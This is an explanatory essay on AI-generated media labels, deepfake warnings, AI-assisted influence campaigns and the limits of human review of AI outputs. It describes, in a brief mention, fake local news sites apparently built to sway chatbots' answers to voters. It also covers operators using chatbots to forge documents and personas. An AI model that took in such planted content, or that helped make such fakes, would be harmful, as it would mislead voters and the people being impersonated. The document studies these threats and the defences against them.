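A photograph persuades people partly because it seems to record something that happened. Learning that an AI generated the image removes that evidence, so a label should matter more for an image than for an argument.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had no label, a label about how the image was made, a label about its potential to mislead, or both labels. Participants reported how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

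Every label reduced belief, but the size of the reduction depended on the wording. In the first experiment, an "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average viewer from the 50th percentile of the unlabelled group to roughly the 44th. A "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, enough to move an average viewer to about the 37th percentile.

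Sharing was harder to change, and the plain "AI-Generated" label made no significant difference to it in either experiment. In the first experiment, the labels that called the content artificial, manipulated or false reduced people's stated willingness to share it, but the effects on sharing were generally weaker in the second. People may share an image because it is funny or suits their politics, even if they doubt that it is real.

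The plain label is enough if a platform only wants to tell viewers where an image came from. Participants found it more helpful than the "False" label for understanding how the content had been made. To stop a misleading image from spreading, a platform probably needs a warning about the content, which requires someone to check it first.

Wittenberg and colleagues placed a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had not noticed it at first. Labels may be even easier to miss outside an experiment. The American Prospect describes a deepfake that the National Republican Senatorial Committee released during the 2026 midterm campaign. It appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud. The words "AI Generated" were in tiny letters in the bottom right corner.

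### Doubt about true content

People in these experiments believed posts less when they carried an "AI-Generated" label, even though the label did not state that anything was false. They took AI origin as a sign that a post was false. They were right in this case because all the images were misleading, but the same reasoning would lead readers to doubt a true news story illustrated with an AI-generated image.

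*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. Labels on the AI images helped participants reject false claims, but also made them less likely to believe true ones. Participants also became more likely to believe misleading posts with human-made images, which carried no label. They seem to have treated the missing label as evidence that the post was true. Wittenberg and colleagues call this risk "implied authenticity".

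The Debrief, a news site, reports on another study in which disclosing the use of AI made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Together with Ji and Zhang's studies, this suggests that labeling messages as AI-generated can change how much people trust them without making people better at telling true from false.

### Warnings about deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made video that appears to show someone saying or doing something they did not. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether viewers who know that a video is a deepfake still treat it as evidence.

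Their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 participants, used a video in which a fictional council official, John Carter, seems to admit taking a bribe. The third, with 223 participants, used a video in which a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, seems to confess to eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a specific warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read a general warning that deepfakes exist. The researchers also filmed real versions with actors and showed them under the same conditions, so some participants were falsely warned that a real video was a deepfake.

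Participants then judged whether the person was guilty and explained why. The table shows the share who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, deepfake | not tested | not tested | 53.3% |
| Experiment 2, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Experiment 2, real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
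| Experiment 3, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Experiment 3, real video | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning cut reliance on the deepfake by more than a third in both experiments that allow the comparison, but about half of the warned viewers still relied on the video. When the researchers hid the incriminating words behind slot machine noise, only 10% to 12% of viewers thought Carter was guilty based on the video.

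Disbelief in the warning does not explain the result. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 53.8% of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the third experiment, 50.0% of the equivalent group did the same.

People who received the general warning were no more likely to think that the deepfake was fake, but they judged Carter less harshly after watching either the deepfake or the real video. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because such warnings may spread distrust of all video. False accusations carry a similar risk. In an experiment by Hameleers and Marquart, people found an authentic video less credible when it was described as misinformation or disinformation. The effect lasted three days, though their views on the policy in the video did not change.

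Some groups in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments were small, with only 34 people in the second experiment seeing the deepfake with a specific warning. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two follow-up experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a local politician. A specific warning again reduced the video's influence without removing it. Even combined with a voiceover stating that the witness had convictions for fraud, the warning removed only about half of the effect.

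Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike a gap in a story. The warning removes the only suspect without offering another explanation for the accident, so viewers keep relying on the explanation they have. If this is right, a correction should work better when it also explains what really happened.

A more serious problem is that John Carter, the man in the deepfake, is fictional. Some participants who called him guilty may simply have been answering according to the story. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although they found no sign of it in the participants' written explanations. Spearing and colleagues' larger experiments have the same weakness, because their politician was also invented.

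### Fact-checks and reputations

Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues studied deepfakes of real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). They surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times over a week in 2021, according to Petrova's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (2026). The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

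Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians fell anyway, most steeply among people who had supported them. Some participants then read a fact-check refuting the video point by point, which made them believe it even less but did not restore the politician's reputation. General advice on spotting false news, which other participants read beforehand, had almost no effect.

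The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. In an election campaign, that may still be too late, and an opponent could release another video. But viewers in a real campaign would also hear the politician's reply. The videos had visible flaws and used voice actors, so a modern deepfake might be harder to recognise.

*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos that suggested a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged reputations, while text-only fakes did not, but fact-checks by journalists reduced the damage. The two studies may disagree because they used different fakes. A viewer can drop a specific accusation once a journalist has disproved it, but may find it harder to lose the impression left by seeing a politician give an extremist speech.

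Labels and fact-checks inform the audience, but they may not protect a bystander such as the politician in the video. A viewer who correctly concludes that the video is fake may still think less of the politician. Stopping the video before anyone sees it may help the politician more than informing every viewer. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that platforms should consider removing deepfakes as well as labelling them.

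### Content that never gets a label

Experimenters can make sure that a label appears and is correct, but platforms often do neither. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, which are expected under EU law to address the risks from deepfakes. Experts reviewed 500 posts from a larger collection on sensitive topics. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified had a label from the platform, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

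The platforms missed many easy cases too. When the researchers uploaded AI-generated content with standard markers of its origin built into the files, the platforms labelled 61% of it. They also often removed the markers, which makes it harder for anyone who downloads the content to check where it came from.

These gaps limit how much even a well-worded label can help. If viewers come to expect labels on AI content, they may be more inclined to believe unlabelled deepfakes.

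## Disinformation: what changes when the reviewer intends to deceive

Someone who forges a document with AI may check the output as carefully as the doctor who wanted the patient to get well, but with the aim of fooling people. Readers of the forgery then depend on editors, fact-checkers and platform moderators, who see the content later or not at all.

### Falsity and intent

*Misinformation* is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. *Disinformation* is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive.

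| | Someone intends to deceive | Nobody intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| **The content is false** | A forged "leaked" document | A newspaper prints a quotation that an AI model invented |
| **The content is true** | A true report that a campaign sends only to its rival's supporters | An accurate score in a benefit decision |

An editor who catches an honest mistake in a newspaper story helps both the readers and the reporter. A forger also wants a document without mistakes, but only because mistakes might reveal the forgery.

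A true report is harder to classify. Suppose a campaign hears of a two-hour queue at one polling station. It uses AI to identify its rival's likely supporters across the city and sends them the news, hoping they will assume every station is as bad and stay home. A fact-checker would find the message accurate. It counts as disinformation only if "misleading" covers the impression a message leaves as well as its wording.

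In the benefit case, software correctly calculates that a claimant earns too much to qualify, and an official refuses the claim. Nobody has deceived anyone, but the calculation may change the claimant's life more than a forged document would.

AI can influence non-users without disinformation, even when it is used openly to make political propaganda. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), researchers interviewed influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India who wanted to persuade rather than deceive. They often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

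Disinformation can also exist without influencing non-users, because some of it reaches nobody and some reaches users instead. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites in 14 US states. Researchers believe its purpose is to make chatbots favour certain candidates. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is a user, but doesn't know where the answer came from.

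Sometimes a source is deceptive even though its content is accurate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel promoted by ChatGPT accounts that were very likely based in Russia. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. The copied articles made the institute look respectable, and it also published a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The copied articles may well have been accurate, so checking them sentence by sentence would have missed the deception.

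### Review that serves the deceiver

Human review serves the aims of whoever employs the reviewer. A hospital wants its reviewers to catch a wrong dose, while a propagandist wants reviewers to catch an article that strays from the message or contains clumsy English.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation with several layers of review. Anthropic links it to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an Iranian opposition group. The operators had an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude model read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations in his name. "Content correctors" passed the operation's material to managers, and a committee gave approval. This human review did nothing to protect the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

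Other deceivers hardly review their output. Anthropic also found one person in Bangladesh who used one program to produce invented news in batches of 15 headlines and three full stories, and another to schedule the resulting videos on YouTube. Requiring a human check would only have given that same person a chance to improve the fakes.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, measured how much human help adds to the persuasiveness of AI propaganda. They surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021, when GPT-3 was a leading model. They started from six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert Iranian or Russian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating its main point and three propaganda articles on other topics as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the same topic.

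Each participant rated six one-sentence claims, one per topic. They rated four without reading anything and two after reading an article. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border.

| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, with no selection for content | 43.5% |
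| GPT-3 articles, after a person removed those that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from prompts that a person had edited | 46.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

After a reviewer removed only two of the 18 articles, the difference in persuasiveness between the remaining articles and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. Editing the prompts to state the claim plainly and correct the English in the examples worked about as well. GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points without either step and by 28.3 points with both.

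The last figure is probably too high. The researchers used the survey results to identify the best articles, and the best of three results is usually due partly to luck. A real propagandist would have to guess which article was best or pay for a test. Participants also answered right after reading, so the experiment did not measure how long they kept believing the claims.

Readers could be influenced by an article without trusting it. Of those who read the original propaganda, 47.4% agreed with its claim but only 38.7% found it trustworthy. Readers rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly as the originals for credibility and writing style.

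### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Goldstein and colleagues produced their AI propaganda themselves. In *Generative propaganda* (a different work from the interview study), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined DC Weekly, a real site that switched to AI. The site looked like an American news outlet, but its journalists were fictional. In December 2023 the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation.

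The site copied other outlets' articles almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when its operators began having an AI model rewrite them. Wack and colleagues could date the change because some articles still contained the model's notes to the operators. One note began, "Please note: The tone of the article is critical of the US position". A careful reviewer would have deleted such notes, so the operators' poor review helped investigators.

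The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before the switch. It also covered a wider range of topics, with more articles about guns, crime and international news. Previously, the operators had mostly copied outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With AI, they could take a mainstream or Russian-language article and add the slant themselves.

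To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with their main claims. The AI versions were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

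This does not prove that AI matched human propagandists, because most of the earlier articles were stolen from other outlets. Wack and colleagues also can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing. The extra articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a working newspaper. The stories that mattered to the operators were fewer and carefully invented, such as the claim that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that claim on social media.

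### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

Much better models were available by 2026, but the two campaigns described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published that October, still relied heavily on people. One was run from Russia and the other apparently from Iran, and OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian operators controlled a supposed research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. Its local employees did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work, not AI text.

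The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake recordings. In *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, Johnson (2026) describes a recording that circulated during protests in Bolivia. In it, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

But the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, also reports that they used it to update their bosses. So a human oversaw this campaign too, and presumably wanted to know whether the false stories were spreading.

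The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets, mostly small or medium-sized, though one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to help polish the articles and write the pitches. They also used it to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

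The articles had an advantage over the comments because real editors put them in front of existing readers. These reviewers worked for the outlets and not for the deceivers, but they still let the articles through, perhaps because the text was competent and they did not check whether its author existed.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far content spreads beyond a campaign's own accounts. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. None of the five operations it reported in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

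A high score does not mean that people believed the content. Fact-checks and official denials count as signs of spread, so the Bolivian denial was evidence for a higher score even if it convinced everyone who read it. The extra reach also can't be credited to AI alone. OpenAI judged that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, and that AI made some of the work easier.

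### Fact-checkers, moderators and volunteer raters

People who examine deceptive content after its release are often slow to expose the whole campaign. The earliest known article by the invented Iranian journalists appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's report. The Burke Institute's website dated from February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI wrote about it, and CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the site stayed online afterwards. Sites similar to DC Weekly appeared within months of its exposure. Reviewers can check a single claim much sooner, but the rest of the campaign keeps running.

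How much moderators remove depends on the platform. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, which ran fake accounts on several social networks. Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's accounts on its network, while researchers complained that X had taken "minimal action". AI companies can also look for customers who intend to deceive, but they see only what passes through their own models. For example, ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the Burke Institute, but none of the articles on the institute's website.

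The people behind Operation Overload sent their fakes to hundreds of news and fact-checking organisations and asked them to investigate. A published fact-check shows the fake to new readers, and investigating it takes time that fact-checkers could have spent on other work.

Reviewers also have to judge the content correctly. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism more than half the time. This is a serious problem for software that detects AI text, but it matters less to a fact-checker, who needs to know whether a claim is true, such as the claim that La Paz is about to lose its water.

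Ordinary readers can also do quite well when asked to judge whether a tweet is true, though people scrolling through a feed are probably less alert. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment in which 697 people assessed true and false tweets. They scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets by humans and 0.89 for those by GPT-3.

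Investigators can also ignore the text and look at how accounts behave. Anthropic noticed that supposedly independent news sites had published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. That pattern would be just as suspicious if people had written the articles.

X also relies on volunteers, who write short context notes for misleading posts and rate each other's notes. A note appears publicly only when enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X now lets AI programs write notes too, but human volunteers still rate them. Unlike the propagandist's "content correctors", these volunteers review AI output on behalf of readers.

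AI can draft a note in seconds, but raters must still approve it before it appears. Suppose a false post gets 70% of its views on the first day and the note appears the next morning. Even a perfect note comes too late for those views. Requiring agreement between raters with opposing views makes it harder for one political side to push through a false note, but it can also hold back an accurate note on a divisive subject.

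These reviewers can do little about the true report of the queue, because it contains nothing to correct. Even when they identify a fake, a warning may not undo its influence, as the deepfake experiments showed.

### Whether AI makes disinformation more dangerous

Those who think AI greatly increases the danger argue first that it makes disinformation cheaper to produce. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, says in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI lets many more firms offer influence campaigns for hire. The Regulatory Review cites a count of more than 1,200 AI-generated fake news sites by 2024, ten times as many as before. The US government has also cut offices that shared information about foreign campaigns with companies, so fewer people may be looking for these campaigns.

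AI may also make repetition more effective. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) describes campaigns that exploit this by pasting the same message in many places. Identical posts are easy to spot, but Goldstein and colleagues expect that AI could express one story in many ways, so that the posts would look more like the views of separate people.

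Sceptics reply that producing content was never the hardest part. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that operators still have to get it in front of people and make it seem credible. A case in Anthropic's report supports him. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. Most of the articles Anthropic identified got little visible response. But Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it could build an audience, so the agency might have done better with more time.

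Demand also limits the influence of disinformation. OpenAI describes a covert Chinese campaign that tried to exploit Americans' existing worries about data centres and energy prices, but it found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) found only limited evidence that Russian operations had influenced voters. Goldstein himself, quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, warns against assuming that a campaign works just because it uses AI.

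The sceptics have the better evidence on what has happened so far. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since companies cannot report campaigns that nobody has detected.

AI can also help operators reach an audience, so distribution is not a fixed limit. The Iranian operators used it to write pitches, and the editors who accepted them provided the readers. Russian state media already have an audience, and Anthropic confirmed that material written with Claude had gone on air. If fake local news sites can change chatbots' answers to voters, their operators can reach those voters without any followers.

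When campaigns cost less, operators can also run more of them and tolerate more failures. If one campaign in 50 spreads widely, running 500 campaigns instead of 50 would produce ten successes instead of one, even if AI didn't help any of them find readers. The true increase would probably be smaller, because the campaigns would compete for the same people's attention.

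## The argument that human review protects non-users

Even a reviewer who has no wish to deceive anyone needs more than good intentions. The claim that a patient is safe because a doctor reads each draft rests on five premises:

- *Timing*: a person sees the output before it takes effect.
- *Judgement*: that person can tell a good output from a bad one.
- *Motive*: the person wants what protects the non-user.
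- *Power*: the person has the time and authority to change the output.
- *Reach*: the correction reaches the person affected.

A wrong output gets through if any one of these five premises fails. If each premise held for 90% of wrong drafts, and the failures were unrelated, all five would hold for 59%. But failures tend to occur together, since a doctor with too little time also judges worse, so the true figure would probably be between 59% and 90%.

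### Timing and judgement

AI systems can produce outputs faster than people can read them. A doctor who spent three minutes on each draft would need 500 hours to review 10,000. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), says that real-time review may not be feasible when several AI agents work together.

One answer is to let software choose which outputs a person sees. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, suggest a hiring tool that exempts from human review the applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly, so that the reviewer has fewer cases to read. They also describe a method in which the AI produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person picks one.

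Reviewing only the files that software selects keeps review affordable, but protection then depends on the selection. Suppose the software passes 1,000 of 10,000 files to a reviewer, and those contain 300 of the 500 errors. However good the reviewer is, the other 200 errors affect people because nobody checks those files during what the EDPS calls the "critical window" for intervention, the period before an output takes effect.

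Judgement is harder to secure. Organisations often adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Explanations of the software's predictions do not reliably help reviewers, and in some of the studies he cites they made people trust wrong recommendations more. The output also affects what reviewers notice. For example, a judge who has seen a high risk score pays more attention to evidence that fits it.

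Experience can make this worse. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. A doctor who has read 200 sound drafts in a row has good reason to relax, and a rare serious error may not be enough to make her careful again.

However, a reviewer who is no better than the software on average can still correct it when she has information it lacks. For example, a doctor who remembers that the woman with the tablet fainted last spring can correct a draft based on a record that leaves this out. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Reviewers may also do better if they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's output, although people like such systems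 less. This would defeat the purpose of drafted replies, because the doctor would have to work out the answer first.

### Motive and power

Many reviewers have other duties that conflict with protecting the people affected. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who has to correct unfairness in an AI ranking and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to be fair is to invite people who look weaker on paper, she can't do both. Holding reviewers accountable can also discourage them from correcting outputs. Someone who has to file a report after every override may leave an output alone because she doubts she could justify changing it.

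*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that reviewers are more likely to have good intentions if their work is motivating and satisfying, but it acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests. A more direct remedy is to give the review to someone who gains nothing from the result. The assumption that reviewers have good intentions is probably safest when the reviewer has a professional duty to the person affected, as a doctor does, and weakest when the reviewer's employer saves money by denying the person's request.

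Even a willing reviewer may be unable to act. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or raising objections that the workplace ignores by default. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an organisation can keep its reviewers in name while denying them time, evidence or authority. Productivity targets can have the same effect if they reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

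In principle, this premise is the easiest to fix, because the deployer sets the caseload and grants the authority. But checking costs money. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked drafts by another AI. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. The AI reviewer checked almost everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that error rate.

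Employers face the same calculation, although these results are not direct evidence of how people behave. As AI systems improve, their error rate may fall so low that checking their outputs costs an employer more than it saves. The employer will then stop paying for review unless it also counts the harm to the patient.

### Reach

If a doctor corrects a draft before sending it, the patient receives the correction automatically. People rarely receive corrections automatically once an output has taken effect. Green notes that many people lack the means to ask for a review, and those who do ask may wait a long time. For example, a claimant who wins her appeal after six months may already have lost her flat.

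A late correction can still help other people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish *real-time* oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-generated report, from *systemic* oversight, in which developers look at many results and retrain or redesign the system. They add *compliance* oversight, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. If the radiologist tells the developers about the error, future patients benefit. But a bystander falsely accused in an AI summary needs the correction to reach everyone who read the summary.

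### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by four conditions that the reviewer must meet:

- *Causal power*: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and how to reduce it.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
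- *Fitting intentions*: she intends what her role requires, which here means reducing risk.

Gaube and colleagues build on this work. In their account, monitoring requires that relevant information is available and that reviewers detect it and interpret it correctly, while intervention requires that the reviewer can act and that a suitable action is feasible.

| Premise | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
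|---|---|---|
| Timing | Part of causal power and epistemic access | Timely information, feasible action |
| Judgement | Epistemic access | Detection and interpretation |
| Motive | Fitting intentions | Willingness, as part of capability |
| Power | Causal power and self-control | Capability and feasibility |
| Reach | Causal power over the system's effects | An action that addresses the risk |

The match is close, but self-control includes the ability to concentrate, which the five premises leave out. A reviewer may have plenty of time and full authority and still be unable to concentrate, because the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The power premise therefore has to cover attention as well as time.

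The five premises give more prominence than either framework to what happens after the reviewer acts, because a non-user also needs the corrected output to reach them. Both frameworks mention the effects of an intervention, but their conditions mostly describe the reviewer and her surroundings. Melanie Fink's analysis of the AI Act, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), has the same emphasis. Its three markers of effective oversight are authority, comprehension and environment.

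Gaube and colleagues' framework can expose gaps before anyone is harmed. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might have left a problem to the other.

### How many errors remain after review

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. The *catch rate*, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *false override rate*, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes for the worse. If the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer misses e(1 − d) and spoils (1 − e)f, which gives:

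Error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces the number of errors only if this is smaller than e, which is the same as saying:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. At an error rate of 5% it is 19, so the catch rate must exceed 19 times the false override rate. At an error rate of 1%, the catch rate must exceed 99 times the false override rate.

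Suppose Eva and Frank each review 10,000 files. Eva catches 60% of errors and makes 2% of correct files wrong, while Frank catches 40% of errors and makes 3% of correct files wrong.

| Reviewer | AI error rate | Errors by the AI alone | Errors missed | Correct files spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| Frank | 5% | 500 | 300 | 285 | 585 |
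| Eva | 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |

Frank makes things worse overall even though he corrects 200 errors. Eva improves on the AI when it is wrong 5% of the time, but if she works the same way with a better AI, she more than doubles its errors. When the AI's error rate is 1%, even a reviewer who caught every mistake would do more harm than good if they spoiled more than about one in 99 correct files.

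The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. At the 5% error rate, Eva corrects the files of 300 people and introduces errors into those of another 190, who would have been better off without her review.

An auditor could not tell Eva from Frank by counting overrides, because at that error rate she changes 490 files and he changes 485. Green notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. But a manager who responded by rewarding disagreement would probably raise the false override rate.

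### When some errors are worse than others

The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad. Suppose instead that each AI error is a dangerous dose, while each false override sends a patient for a blood test she doesn't need. If a dangerous dose is ten times as bad as an unneeded test, the AI alone causes 5,000 units of harm. With Frank reviewing, the total falls to 3,285, although the number of errors rises. For his review to reduce harm, his catch rate now has to be only 1.9 times his false override rate.

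Wrongly overriding software can also do more harm than missing one of its errors. Suppose software clears 10,000 people of a crime, 500 of them wrongly. Each time Eva wrongly overrides it, an innocent person becomes a suspect. If this is ten times as bad as missing a guilty person, her review raises the harm from 500 units to 2,100. Benk (2026) similarly argues that an analyst who needs less evidence to confirm a suspect will make more false accusations, even if overall accuracy stays high.

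Whether review helps therefore depends partly on who decides how much each cost matters. A hospital that pays for the blood tests may give their cost more weight than the patient would.

### Signal detection

*Signal detection theory* explains why catch rates and false override rates tend to rise together. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two overlap, so a reviewer has to decide how much suspicion justifies acting. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use the theory to separate two things that a catch rate combines. *Sensitivity* is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Response bias* is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she has noticed.

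The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (a different quantity from the catch rate d):

d′ = z(d) − z(f)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Assuming that suspicion follows normal curves of equal width for wrong and correct outputs, Eva's sensitivity is 2.31 and Frank's is 1.63.

Suppose Eva's manager tells her to be more suspicious. If her sensitivity stays the same and she now catches 80% of errors, her false override rate rises from 2% to about 7%. At an AI error rate of 5%, she leaves about 780 errors, twice as many as before and more than the AI's own 500.

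If all errors are equally bad, Frank should override only when the signs he sees are at least 19 times as likely in a wrong output as in a correct one. He would then catch only 16% of errors but spoil 0.4% of correct files, leaving about 460 errors instead of 585. If missing an error is ten times as bad as a false override, he should override on much weaker evidence.

A deployer that judges reviewers only by their catch rate would therefore prefer the version of Frank who does more damage. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about tests of people who check AI work, and recommends mixing true but surprising statements with the errors and scoring whether people leave the true ones alone.

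A reviewer's sensitivity can also change with the system under review. In face matching, it depends on the algorithm and its settings, according to *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026). A plausible reason is that once an algorithm stops making obvious mistakes, only the hard ones are left for people to catch. A hospital that measured how often its doctors catch a model's errors would have to measure it again after upgrading the model.

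Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer can't detect unfair outputs without a standard of fairness. Someone checking a shortlist might ask whether equally qualified men and women got the same score, or whether the same share of men and women made the shortlist. These tests can produce different results, and a reviewer who sees only one applicant's file may be unable to apply either.

### Reasons for review that do not depend on catching errors

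Some defenders of human review would keep it even if it caught few mistakes. They argue, for three reasons, that a person should take part in serious decisions about other people.

The first reason for human review is dignity. Official decisions should respond to a person's circumstances, but software applies rules fixed in advance. Green takes this concern seriously and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by algorithms. Protesters against one such system carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms". Someone facing prison may reasonably want a judge to hear her, even if the judge nearly always agrees with the risk score.

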